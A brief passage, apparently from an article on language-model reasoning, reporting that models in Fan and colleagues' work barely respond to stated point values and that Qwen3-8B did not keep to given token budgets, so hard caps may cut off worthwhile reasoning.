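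Users could correct for this if they could tell the model how much they value an answer and how much they mind waiting for it. But Fan and colleagues' models hardly responded to stated point values, and Qwen3-8B didn't keep to the token budgets it was given. A user can still impose a hard cap from outside, but it will sometimes stop the model when a few hundred more tokens would have been worth the delay.
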